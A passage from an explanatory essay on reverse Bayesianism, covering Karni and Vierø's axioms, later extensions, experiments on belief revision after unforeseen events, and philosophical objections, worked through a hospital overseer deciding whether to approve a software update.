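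### The axioms

Karni and Vierø derive their rule from axioms about preferences. The preferences cover bets as well as real options, where a bet can give any lottery over the known consequences in each state. Five of the axioms are standard in expected utility theory and apply at each level of awareness separately:

- The person can rank any two bets, and her rankings are transitive.
- No bet is infinitely better or worse than another.
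- Mixing two bets with the same third bet, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking (independence).
- Replacing a lottery with a better one in a non-null event improves a bet (monotonicity).
- She is not indifferent among all bets.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if she had credences and values and maximised expected value. But the axioms allow her credences and values to change in any way when she discovers something. Karni and Vierø add three axioms to connect her preferences before and after the discovery.

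| Axiom | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk preferences | All discoveries | Lotteries over old consequences, with known odds, keep their ranking |
| Awareness consistency | New consequences and new links | Two bets that give the same results in every new state keep their old ranking |
| Projection consistency | New acts | Bets on old states rank as before when they become bets on the finer states that replace them |

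The invariant risk preferences axiom requires the overseer to keep the same values for the outcomes she already knew about. She was indifferent between the old system and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of a working update and a one-third chance of an outage, and she must remain so. Without the axiom, hearing about wrong records could make her more afraid of computer trouble in general and lower her value for an outage from −20 to −30. Installing the update would then be worth 8 − 6 = 2 instead of 4, even before she gave wrong records any credence.

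The constant ratio follows from the awareness consistency axiom. Suppose she can choose between a prize worth 1 to her if the update works and a prize worth 4 if it causes an outage. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, she is indifferent. After talking with the technician, she sees that neither bet pays anything if the records get mixed up. Since both bets give the same result in this new state, the axiom requires her to remain indifferent, which is possible only if she still considers "works" four times as likely as "outage". Karni and Vierø compare this to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that a choice between two options should not depend on cases where they give the same result.

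Karni and Vierø presented invariant risk preferences as the axiom that links different levels of awareness, but it turned out to be redundant. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, credit Dominiak and Tserenjigmid with showing this. The argument is fairly simple for new consequences. Two lotteries over old consequences can be turned into bets by adding the same result to both in every new state. These bets rank as the lotteries did before the discovery, by awareness consistency, and as the lotteries do after it, by monotonicity, so the lotteries' ranking cannot have changed. This redundancy makes the axiom useful for testing the theory, because anyone whose attitude to risk changes with her awareness must violate awareness consistency or monotonicity.

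### The rule as a formula

Let π be the person's credences before the discovery and π′ her credences after it. Karni and Vierø prove that her preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if she maximises expected value both before and after, keeps her values for the old consequences, and revises her credences as follows. For an expansion, any two old feasible states s and t satisfy

π′(s) / π′(t) = π(s) / π(t).

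If the new states receive a total credence of q, this means that π′(s) = (1 − q) × π(s) for every old state.

For a refinement, let E(s) be the set of finer states that replace s. Then

π′(E(s)) / π′(E(t)) = π(s) / π(t).

The finer states together cover everything the old ones did, so the totals do not change and π′(E(s)) = π(s). Suppose the AI system's operators add the paper backup to its model. "Outage with the backup" and "outage without it" must together receive exactly the credence that "outage" had before. The rule does not determine how to divide it between them. (Karni and Vierø's own refinements come from new acts, but the same formula works for a new distinction.)

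When someone discovers a new link, they revise their beliefs by the same formula as for expansions, which moves credence from feasible states to states that used to be null. Conditionalisation cannot move credence to null states.

Because the result is an "if and only if", anyone who thinks an overseer may reasonably change the ratio, as several philosophers do, has to say which axiom she may violate.

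### What the rule leaves open for the hospital

If wrong records get a credence of q, "works" gets 0.8(1 − q) and "outage" gets 0.2(1 − q). The value of installing is then

10 × 0.8(1 − q) − 20 × 0.2(1 − q) − 100q = 4(1 − q) − 100q = 4 − 104q.

This is zero when q = 4/104, or about 0.038, the same threshold as for a catch-all valued at −100. She approves the update if q is below that threshold and refuses if it is above.

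| q | Works | Outage | Value of installing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | Approve |
| 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 2.96 | Approve |
| 0.03 | 0.776 | 0.194 | 0.88 | Approve |
| 0.04 | 0.768 | 0.192 | −0.16 | Refuse |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 | −6.4 | Refuse |

Under the rule, the old outcomes keep their proportions and values, so she can reuse her old result of 4 as a single number and mix it with the new outcome. But she still needs q, and the rule permits either verdict because it allows any value of q from 0 up to but not including 1.

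In this example, q also matters more than the ratio. Suppose she broke the rule and took all of q from "works". The value of installing would be 4 − 110q, and she would refuse if q were above 0.036. If she took all of it from "outage", the value would be 4 − 80q, and she would refuse if q were above 0.05. So she would install if she gave wrong records a credence of 0.02 and refuse if she gave them 0.10, whichever old outcome lost credence.

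Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but they don't consider this a serious limitation. Standard Bayesianism does not supply prior probabilities either. Savage's theory derives them from a person's choices, and an observer could likewise derive the new credences from the choices the person makes after her discovery. This is a good defence of a theory that describes people whose choices we can observe, but it doesn't help an overseer who has yet to choose. She has to get q from somewhere else, such as the technician, the records of other hospitals or the AI system.

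### Extensions of the model

The ratio rule does not require people to maximise expected value. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, assume only that a person has a single set of credences, uses them to turn each option into a lottery, and prefers lotteries that give better chances of better results. An overseer who gives extra weight to small risks of disaster can meet these assumptions. She would keep the ratio at 4 to 1, but would probably refuse the update at a lower q than 0.038.

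In the original model, a person can rule out old states by finding that a link she believed in does not exist, but discovering a new consequence never rules any out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø allow that it can. They describe an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without the drug, he is sure he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being ready next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. This adds a consequence, never competing again, and also rules out being ready next month, because he would need rehabilitation.

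In the revised model, only states that are feasible both before and after the discovery keep their probability ratios. In the athlete's case, only one old state remains feasible, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule does not constrain his new credences. Whether a discovery rules anything out depends on the person's theory of how things work, which the model does not describe.

The timing of a discovery can affect decisions. Suppose the overseer gives wrong records a credence of 0.05, and later works out that the update cannot cause an outage, whether or not it has this fault. If she decides before working this out, installing is worth −1.2 and she refuses. Once she has worked it out, she removes "outage" by ordinary conditionalisation, which leaves a credence of 0.76/0.81, or about 0.94, for "works" and about 0.06 for wrong records. Installing is now worth about 3.2, and she approves.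 Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø make the same point about the athlete, who might still take the drug after learning that it could end his career but before realising that it cannot get him ready by next month.

Chakravarty and colleagues try to complete the rule instead of loosening it. They add an assumption called act independence, which means that the result of one act gives no information about the result of another. They suggest that this is reasonable for whether fracking contaminates groundwater and whether imported liquefied gas explodes. It is unreasonable for a person's chances of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is.

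Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 0.03 chance that the update would mix up the records and a 0.01 chance that the old system would. Under act independence, these two numbers and her old credences determine the probability of every state.

| If she installs | If she keeps the old system | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Service as before | 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.76824 |
| Outage | Service as before | 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.19206 |
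| Wrong records | Service as before | 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0297 |
| Works | Wrong records | 0.97 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.00776 |
| Outage | Wrong records | 0.97 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00194 |
| Wrong records | Wrong records | 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 |

Installing is worth 0.88 and keeping the old system is worth −1, so she installs. Without act independence, the rule fixes the 4 to 1 ratio only in the first two rows, where neither option mixes up the records. If the old system would mix them up, the update might be more or less likely to cause an outage. But those cases are rare enough that installing is worth between 0.64 and 0.94 whatever the dependence between the two systems. Her choice depends on the 0.03 and the 0.01, which act independence does not supply. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that a person learns such numbers as part of the discovery.

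When the discovery is a new act, independence can be the wrong assumption altogether. Suppose it occurs to the overseer, leaving wrong records aside, that she could try the update on one ward first. She thinks the trial has a 0.8 chance of going well, the same as the full installation. If the two were independent, both would go well with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the trial would tell her nothing. Chakravarty and colleagues give a formula for the dependent case. If p is the old credence that the full installation works, d the chance that the trial goes well, and ρ the correlation between the two, then the probability that both go well is

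dp + ρ√(d(1 − d)p(1 − p)).

With a correlation of 0.5, the credence that both the trial and the full installation work is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.72. The credence that the full installation works is still 0.8, as the refinement rule requires. After a good trial it rises to 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, which makes installing worth 7, and after a bad one it falls to 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, which makes installing worth −8. She would install only after a good trial, so trying one ward first is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, minus the loss from the delay. This is more than the 4 she gets from installing everywhere at once, but only because the results are correlated.

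Two other extensions allow for an overseer who is less sure of her credences. Chakravarty and colleagues report that in Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's extension, a discovery can leave a person with a range of credences, and she then judges each option by the credence that makes it look worst. If the overseer could say only that q was between 0.01 and 0.05, the value of installing would range from 2.96 down to −1.2. She would judge installing by the −1.2 and refuse.

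Schipper (2025) considers someone who has several sets of credences, trusts them to different degrees and acts on the one she trusts most. Suppose the overseer has one view on which the vendor is careful and the update works with probability 0.8, and another on which the vendor is careless and the probability is 0.6. She trusts the first slightly more. When she discovers the possibility of wrong records, she revises each view by the ratio rule and also revises how much she trusts each one. If she now trusts the second view more, the ratio of "works" to "outage" in the credences she acts on drops from 4 to 1.5. An observer would think she had broken the rule, although she applied it to both views. She would also refuse the update at any q, since on the second view installing it was worth −2 even before the discovery.

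### Whether choices can show that someone broke the rule

Because the rule leaves q free, violations are hard to detect. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, proved that when a person discovers new consequences, the model permits arbitrary reversals in her preferences over the acts actually open to her, even if an observer knows exactly how she ranks the consequences.

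In the hospital example, the overseer prefers installing the update to keeping the old system before the discovery. Afterwards she may approve or refuse, and an observer who knows that she ranks a working update first and wrong records last can explain either choice with a suitable value of q. To test the ratio, the observer would have to offer her side bets, such as the prizes of 1 and 4 described above. Karni and Vierø's model includes such bets, but a hospital's file of approvals does not.

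Schipper has replied that this criticism targets the state space Karni and Vierø use, in which states are built from acts and consequences. Someone could apply the ratio rule to states described in another way, for example by what is wrong with the update's code. That protects the rule from the criticism, but doesn't make approvals more informative about an overseer's credences. An auditor who wants to know how she revised them should ask her for her credences before and after the discovery, as experimenters do.

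### Experiments on attitudes to risk

In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) tested whether surprises change people's attitudes to risk. At the University of California, Davis, 437 participants each made 48 choices between a lottery and a sure payment. The first 16 and last 16 rounds used the same lottery, which had five prizes from $0 to $21 and an average of $13.39. The sure payments ranged from $9 to $16.50. From these choices, Ma and Schipper estimated the sure amount that each person considered as good as the lottery.

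In the middle 16 rounds, the participants faced a different lottery, and what they knew about it depended on their group. The control group saw all five prizes. Another group saw only the prizes of $14, $20 and $25 and had no hint of the others. If someone in this group drew a hidden prize of $0 or $8, a red message on the screen announced it. The experimenters described the odds in relative terms, such as "twice as likely as", because probabilities that didn't add up to 1 would have revealed that some prizes were hidden. Three more groups knew either that some prizes were hidden or that some of the odds were.

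In the last 16 rounds, the group with unsuspected prizes valued the original lottery about the same as the control group did (the estimated difference was 4 cents, with a standard error of 26 cents). The groups who knew that prizes were hidden did not differ significantly from the control group either. Ma and Schipper had expected a difference, and they call the test weak. It used only one lottery to measure attitudes to risk, and only about a third of the participants chose consistently in both the first and last phases. A surprise prize of $0 is also a mild shock, whereas Ma and Schipper cite field studies in which people became more averse to risk after violence or a financial crisis. Learning that a nurse might read the wrong patient's allergies is probably a bigger shock than the $0 prize but a smaller one than violence or a financial crisis.

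An earlier paper, *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, 2016), reported that people who had faced lotteries with hidden information took fewer risks later, when nothing was hidden. Ma and Schipper suggest an explanation that does not involve a change in attitudes to risk. The earlier lotteries had seven outcomes and the later ones only two, so participants may have suspected that some outcomes were still hidden and allowed for them.

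### Experiments on the ratio

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) tested the ratio rule in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*. Their first experiment had 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. An urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, but the participants did not know these numbers. They watched 20 draws and estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed that it contained a new prize, and emptied it into the first. The new prize was worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. Everyone then estimated the probabilities again, and could earn money for accuracy.

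In half of the sessions, the experimenters gave no warning that the urn might change. In the others, they said at the start that they might add new prizes. In all four combinations of warning and prize, the average ratio between participants' estimates for the two old prizes hardly changed. The true ratio was 0.67, and the widest of the four 95% confidence intervals for the average change ran from −0.06 to 0.14. Participants did respond to the 15 added balls, since their estimates for the old prizes fell by about 8 to 14 percentage points. The true probabilities fell by 8 and 12 points.

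Individual participants varied a lot around the average. Only 68 of the 343 in this analysis kept their ratio exactly constant. In three of the four combinations, about as many people raised it as lowered it. In the fourth, where participants had a warning and the new prize was good, 61 people changed it in one direction and 29 in the other. That difference was statistically significant, although the changes were small. So the rule describes the group well but most individuals only roughly. Rough agreement may be enough for a single overseer, since her verdict depends much more on q than on the exact ratio.

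Before the second urn appeared, 182 of the 193 people who had been warned gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to exactly 100%, leaving no probability for any other prize. Yet the warning raised the price people asked for giving up a draw from the urn, to about 137 tokens on average compared with 110 for people without a warning. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, but add that people who are asked for a selling price tend to focus on what they might lose by selling.

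Their second experiment, at the University of Warwick, had 174 participants instead of the planned 300 because of the pandemic. Each participant drew 30 marbles, with replacement, from each of four virtual urns of 100, without knowing which colours to expect. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour seen so far and how many were of colours not yet seen. The researchers compared the ratios between the estimates for familiar colours just before and just after a new colour appeared. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests.

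Many of these participants kept the ratio constant by leaving their old estimates alone. When a third colour appeared in the second urn, 75 of 169 people kept the ratio, and 46 of those 75 changed neither of their two old estimates. They could do this by moving marbles to the new colour from their catch-all estimate for unseen colours. Everyone had also heard of the colours, so the experiment shows more about how people divide a catch-all than about how they respond to something they had never conceived of.

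Both experiments also made it easy to see that the ratio should stay the same. Pouring new balls into an urn does not change the number of old ones, and drawing a green marble does not change the number of red or blue ones. An overseer who hears about wrong records cannot be sure the ratio stays the same, because whatever mixes up the records might also crash the servers.

The published version of this research, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto, Sofianos and Trautmann, 2025), adds a case in which the old situation may no longer hold. Participants again kept their ratios when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one, much as Schipper's theory allows. Another experiment, *Belief Repair After Neglected Events*, is under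 way. Bossaerts and Vizard registered it in March 2026 with a target of 80 usable participants, and have kept some of the protocol private so that participants do not know in advance what they are supposed to neglect.

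## Whether rational people must follow reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms keeps the ratios between her old credences, but philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person has to satisfy the axioms. If a reasonable person does have to, the overseer must still think "works" four times as likely as "outage" after hearing that the update could mix up the records.

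### The argument for keeping the ratio

Most philosophical defences of the rule start from conditionalisation, which Steele and Stefánsson divide into two requirements. Someone who learns a fact should become certain of it, and her credences conditional on that fact should stay as they were. For example, a player who learns that a face-down card is red should still think hearts as likely as diamonds, because the news says nothing about which red suit it is. Applied to awareness growth, the reasoning goes like this:

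1. An experience should change only the credences it bears on.
2. Hearing of a new possibility does not bear on how likely the old ones are compared with one another.
3. So the ratios between the old credences should stay the same.

Richard Bradley argues this way for both refinement and expansion. On refinement, he argues that finding one's categories too coarse gives no reason to change one's credences in them (quoted in Mahtani 2020, *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*). Wenmackers and Romeijn defend the same rule for mutually exclusive scientific theories.

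### When a new idea favours one old belief over another

Steele and Stefánsson reject step 2. Their first counterexample comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists had never thought of the special theory of relativity, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Einstein's theory implies that it does not. To use invented numbers, suppose a physicist gave "it depends" a credence of 0.9 and "it doesn't" 0.1, then heard of the theory and gave it 0.5. If he split the remaining 0.5 in the old proportion, "it depends" would get 0.45 and "it doesn't" would get 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. His odds would have moved from 9:1 to 9:11, and it is hard to see what he did wrong.

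A defender of the rule can reply that the propositions have changed. On this view, the physicist's old claim that the speed doesn't depend on the observer keeps its old ratio, and a new, relativistic version of the claim is added. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, since the physicist himself would think the claim had stayed the same. Mahtani warns that if every change in awareness produced new propositions, the rule would have no content. They seem to be right, because the same measurement would settle the physicist's bet on the speed of light whether he placed the bet before or after hearing of Einstein.

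In the second case, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning his surprise party, which he had not thought of. He now finds an affair less likely, relative to ordinary friendship, than he did before. The following invented figures show how this could happen.

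| | Affair | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| His credence before he saw her | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance of such a visit, as he first judged it | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| His credence after he saw her | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Chance of such a visit, once he thinks of a party | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| His revised credence | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The party gives friends a reason to meet in secret, so the visit is no longer such strong evidence of an affair.

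Defenders can say that his awareness grew first, with the ratio unchanged, and that he then changed the ratio in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing prompts the second step, which makes it odd and hard to justify. In the table, he does have a reason for the change, but he has it as soon as he thinks of the party, so the two-step story would make him hold, at least briefly, credences that he already has reason to reject. Mahtani raises a further problem for a version in which the new possibility starts with zero credence and gains credence later. Conditionalisation cannot raise a credence of zero, so defenders would need to supply some other rule for the second step.

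The third case, a refinement, returns to the filmgoer who realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. For example, she might have started with a credence of 0.5 in each of "thriller" and "comedy". She might now have a credence of 0.8 in "easy", and a credence in "thriller" of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is difficult. Her overall credence in "thriller" would then be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

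The defenders reply that she had been reasoning sloppily, because she already knew about the owner and so should have expected a simple film, and therefore a thriller, all along. Steele and Stefánsson agree that she had most of what she needed for the inference. But she had not considered language as a way a film can be simple, and she could not connect the owner with thrillers until she did.

### Why old and new beliefs are hard to separate

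A weaker rule fits the physicist. If he supposes that one of the older theories is true, his credences are still in the ratio 0.45 to 0.05, or nine to one. So perhaps people should keep their old credences only on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. Steele and Stefánsson call this awareness rigidity, and think it captures what defenders of the ratio rule care about.

The weaker rule, awareness rigidity, fails for the filmgoer. Her case is a refinement, so the old possibilities still cover everything, and supposing that one of them is true adds nothing. The rule therefore requires her credence in "thriller" to stay at 0.5, but Steele and Stefánsson think she may reasonably raise it. They leave open whether anyone can reasonably violate the rule in an expansion.

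They argue that the problem arises because old and new commitments cannot be cleanly separated. In their model, a possibility is a full list of which simple claims are true. "Thriller" used to cover two possibilities, a French thriller and a German one. After the refinement it covers four, such as "French thriller in easy language", and none of them was among the old possibilities. Every old belief now rests on different possibilities, so the discovery leaves no group of credences in the model untouched.

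This diagnosis may prove less than it seems to, because the possibilities behind the filmgoer's beliefs about tomorrow's weather have changed in the same way, and she can surely leave those beliefs alone. It does show that she can't work out from the structure of the possibilities which credences to hold fixed. She has to judge whether the new idea is evidence for one old belief over another. Steele and Stefánsson accept that if it isn't, the ratio of her credences in the two stays the same.

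### The other tenant and the other side of the coin

Mahtani objects that even this more modest principle is hard to state as a formal test. She examines a test that Steele and Stefánsson proposed, in which two old claims keep the same ratio of probabilities if the new possibility is incompatible with both, or if supposing it true would leave the ratio unchanged.

In her first example, a guest at Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest thinks it is either the landlord or Bob, who is a tenant, and gives each a credence of 0.5. It then occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to see the toss of a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. That person then discovers that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. With illustrative numbers, sensible credences after each discovery might look like this:

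| | First option | Familiar form of the second | New form of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is singing | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Another tenant 0.2 |
| How the coin lands | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.4 | Stonehenge 0.1 |

The guest keeps "landlord" and "Bob" equal, which makes "a tenant is singing" more likely than before. The person with the coin keeps "heads" and "tails" equal and takes the credence for Stonehenge entirely from the lion. The two cases have the same logical form, but the test gives the right answer only for the singer. For the coin, it requires "heads" and "lion" to stay equal, which makes a fair coin more likely to land tails. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will work for both.

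Mahtani explains this by proposing that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the guest hears the singer shout something that reveals there is another tenant. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised, while an old friend who has often stayed in the small flat would be astonished. Because they react differently even though neither had thought of another tenant, Mahtani infers that they already had different dispositions towards the idea. She suggests that in many supposed cases of unawareness, the person may even have had a credence all along. This explains why the singer and the coin call for different revisions, but it helps the overseer little beforehand, because she cannot consult her disposition towards wrong records until someone mentions them.

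### "Works" or "records available"

The hospital case has the same form as Mahtani's examples. Before the discovery, "the update works" and "the records are available" were equivalent for the overseer, and she gave both 0.8. If each had to stay four times as likely as an outage, the two would have to stay equally likely. That would leave zero credence for records that are available but mixed up, so she can preserve only one of the two ratios.

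The label on her first outcome determines whether the discovery is an expansion ("works") or a refinement ("records available"). Suppose she assigns wrong records a probability of 0.06 in either case.

| | Label "works" | Label "records available" |
|---|---|---|
| Available and correct | 0.752 | 0.74 |
| Outage | 0.188 | 0.2 |
| Available but mixed up | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Value of installing | −2.24 | −2.6 |

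The labels lead to different verdicts only if q, her credence in wrong records, is between about 0.036 and 0.038, so they hardly matter to the verdict in this example. But they do affect whether she followed the rule, because the rule forbids taking all of q from the first outcome under the label "works" and requires it under "records available".

Steele and Stefánsson accept this kind of dependence on language. One language might treat "French" as a simple claim, while another has a single word for "French or German". In their model, a person's simple claims define her awareness context, so they expect her choice of claims to affect how she revises. That is reasonable for someone with a settled way of dividing up the possibilities. But an overseer who wrote "works" on a form may never have decided whether the word covered correct records.

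The evidence behind her figures is probably a better guide than the label. If her 0.2 came from a log in which 20 of 100 updates had caused an outage, hearing about mix-ups does not change that count, and "outage" should stay at 0.2, as with the coin. But suppose the log included only 20 outages and 80 updates after which staff had checked the records and found them correct, and left out every update that nobody had checked. Then her evidence is about the ratio of correct records to outages, and she should keep that ratio, as the guest does with Bob and the landlord.

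Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, defends the rule by making this choice a separate stage. A person first revises her awareness by working out which propositions in her new state are the ones she had before, and then extends her credences using a reformulated ratio rule. The overseer would start by deciding whether her old "works" is the new "available and correct" or the new "available". Roussos calls the proposal partial and argues that people should make such identifications conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning the discovery has not disturbed. The proposal lets the rule handle Mahtani's cases, but the rule can guide the overseer only after she has made the harder judgement about which propositions are the same.

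### Whether all awareness growth is refinement

De Canson denies that there are two kinds of awareness growth, because on her orthodox view every new possibility comes from splitting an old one, even if that is only the catch-all. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book, which they think might be a novel, a collection of poems or "something else". Hearing of short stories splits "something else", just as realising that poems can be in verse or prose would split "poems".

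De Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism can't treat splitting "something else" differently from splitting "poems", because it represents only the logical relations between propositions, and these don't mark any proposition as a catch-all. "Not raining" may look like a leftover category beside "raining", but if the same two propositions are called "dry" and "not dry", rain looks like the leftover.

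If the overseer had kept a catch-all of 0.05, valued at −100, she might split it on hearing of wrong records into 0.03 for wrong records and 0.02 for other surprises. Because the catch-all already allowed for such news, her old credences would not have to change, and if she still valued the remaining surprises at −100, installing would be worth −1.2 both before and after the discovery. However, de Canson's paper is about how to represent awareness growth and leaves open which rule should govern it, although Schipper lists her among the defenders of reverse Bayesianism. The refinement view alone would still allow the overseer to decide that 0.05 was too little.

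The view also has trouble with the overseer as she actually was, because she thought "works" and "outage" covered every possibility and so had no catch-all to split. De Canson discusses a similar case, in which a reader is convinced that every book must be a novel or a collection of poems. De Canson regards this as an instance of an older problem, which is that orthodox Bayesianism expects people to recognise every necessary truth and logical relation, though nobody does.

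### When old credences lose their authority

In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) takes six arguments for conditionalisation and asks what each would require after awareness growth. The arguments form three pairs, each with a practical version about the results of one's choices and an epistemic version about the accuracy of one's beliefs. All six support conditionalisation when someone learns a fact, but their conclusions about awareness growth differ.

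| Starting point of the argument | What it requires after awareness growth |
|---|---|
| Plan to revise in the way you expect to turn out best | Nothing |
| Make no plan that is sure to do worse than some alternative | Old credences must be an average of the ones you might move to |
| Move to the credences that your old ones rate most highly | Keep old credences in a refinement; nothing in an expansion |

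The first pair fails because a person needs credences about how her awareness will grow to calculate how well a plan will turn out. She has no such credences, because she would already be aware of any particular new possibility she considered.

The second pair requires very little. Suppose someone thinks her friend Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. She could plan to lower her probability for "left" to 5/12 if she hears of a distinction within the left, and raise it to 7/12 if she hears of one within the right. This plan is bizarre, but it satisfies the second pair because the two new probabilities average 1/2.

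The third pair comes closest to supporting the rule. By the standard measures of accuracy, a person always expects their own credences to be more accurate than any alternative, so without new evidence they have a reason to keep them. When their awareness expands, their old credences no longer give them a reason to keep or change anything, because those credences cover only part of what might happen and can't be used to calculate expected accuracy over all of it.

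Pettigrew thinks the requirement for refinements is too strict. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of 1/3 each. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, because she would have done so if she had known of them from the start. "Liberal" then rises to 1/2, so the ratio of "liberal" to "centrist" goes from one to two.

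Pettigrew says that arguments from a person's old credences work only while those credences still have authority for her. They have this authority because they are how she sees the world, but a discovery can make her step back and reconsider them. Roughly, this happens when she realises that she would now have different credences if she had known of the new possibility from the beginning. The effect is usually local, so a discovery about Jan's politics doesn't disturb her beliefs about the number of white rhinos. The question does not arise for philosophers who hold that a body of evidence permits only one set of credences, because on their view the overseer's evidence would determine her new credences whatever the old ones were.

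In an expansion, the old credences also lead the overseer to accept a pair of bets that can lose her money but never make her any. Suppose she pays 80 cents for a $1 bet on "works" and 20 cents for a $1 bet on "outage". She gets her dollar back if either happens and loses it if the records get mixed up. So once she takes that possibility seriously, she has a reason to lower at least one of her credences, though the bets don't determine which.

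Jan's case depends on the person having no evidence about how common the positions are. An overseer who learns that one outcome has two forms has less reason to abandon her credence of 0.8 if she based it on years of updates than if she got it by dividing her credence among the scenarios that came to mind.

### How a slight doubt can look like breaking the rule

Someone who holds several views and acts on the one she trusts most can seem to violate reverse Bayesianism even though she applies it to all of them. Schipper's 2025 example shows that a little doubt is enough for this to happen. Suppose she puts 90% of her trust in a view that gives a claim p a credence of 1/2, and 10% in a view that gives it 2/3. She acts on the first view, so she treats p and its denial as equally likely.

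She then becomes aware of a second claim, q, which may be true or false whether or not p is. Under the rule, each view's credence in p must stay the same, but the rule leaves open how to divide that credence between "p and q" and "p without q". Suppose she can think of ten ways to do this for the first view and only one for the second. She spreads her 90% evenly, so each version of the first view gets 9%. The single version of the second view still has 10%, which makes it the one she now trusts most, so she acts on it and treats p as twice as likely as its denial.

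Every version of each view obeys reverse Bayesianism, and so does the way she distributes her trust. Schipper shows that her initial doubt about the favoured view can be arbitrarily small if that view splits into enough versions. If her doubt is 1%, a hundred versions are enough.

The result depends on how finely she divides each view and on her acting on only one of them. If she instead averaged all the views, weighted by how much she trusts each, her credence in p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after the discovery. But an overseer might well behave like this if she has one main theory of the vendor and the news leaves her with many versions of it. Schipper still expects the rule to have a bright future in economics, mainly because it lets economists compare people with different levels of awareness. That is a reason to use it in models, but it doesn't settle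 whether everyone must follow it.

### Predicting the overseer's verdict

Suppose the AI system is about to tell the overseer about wrong records and is trying to predict whether she will still approve the update. If she had to follow the rule under the label "works", the prediction would depend only on q, and she would approve for any q below about 0.038. If she may also change the ratio of "works" to "outage", the prediction depends on both q and the new ratio. With her values, she approves if the ratio is greater than (20 + 80q)/(10 − 110q).

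| Credence in wrong records | Ratio of "works" to "outage" above which she approves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 0.06 | 7.3 |
| Above 0.091 | No ratio is high enough |

So the system can predict a refusal fairly confidently if q is large. If q is 0.06, the news would have to make "works" more than seven times as likely as "outage" for the overseer to approve, and reports of a new fault seldom make people that much more optimistic about the old ones. Approvals are harder to predict. If q is 0.02, the rule gives installing a value of 1.92, but the overseer would refuse if the ratio fell from 4 to below about 2.8. This could easily happen if the technician tells her that mix-ups and outages come from the same fault, or if she takes the news as a sign that the vendor is careless.

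The overseer might also try to predict her own response. In a talk on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argued that there are hardly any general constraints on how people respond to awareness growth, but surprisingly strict ones on how they can expect themselves to respond. The averaging requirement that Pettigrew discusses illustrates how such expectations can be constrained. Suppose the overseer has no catch-all, is certain that she will soon hear of some new outcome, and plans to follow the ratio rule. Her credence in "works" can then only fall. She would pay 80 cents today for a bet that pays $1 if the update works. If she then gave the new outcome a credence of 0.05, she would sell the bet tomorrow for 76 cents, losing 4 cents whether or not the update works. If she expects such news, she should lower her credence in "works" now.

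Romanovskiy argues that the ratio rule has exceptions but can still serve as one part of a general procedure for revising credences. The AI system could sensibly start from the old ratio of 4 and then look for reasons why the news might change it. Pettigrew's account suggests that, after telling her about wrong records, the system could ask what credences she would have given "works" and "outage" if she had thought of this outcome from the start. If she answers 0.7 and 0.28, leaving 0.02 for wrong records, the ratio has fallen to 2.5 and installing is worth −0.6. The system should then expect her to refuse, even though the ratio rule alone would have led it to expect approval.

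## Combining opinions about different sets of possibilities

The hospital could merge the overseer's credences with the AI system's and act on the result, instead of predicting her verdict. Pooling rules merge credences, but most apply only when everyone has the same agenda, meaning the set of propositions to which a person assigns credences. The overseer's agenda has no propositions about wrong records, so the usual rules do not cover this case.

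### Linear and geometric pooling

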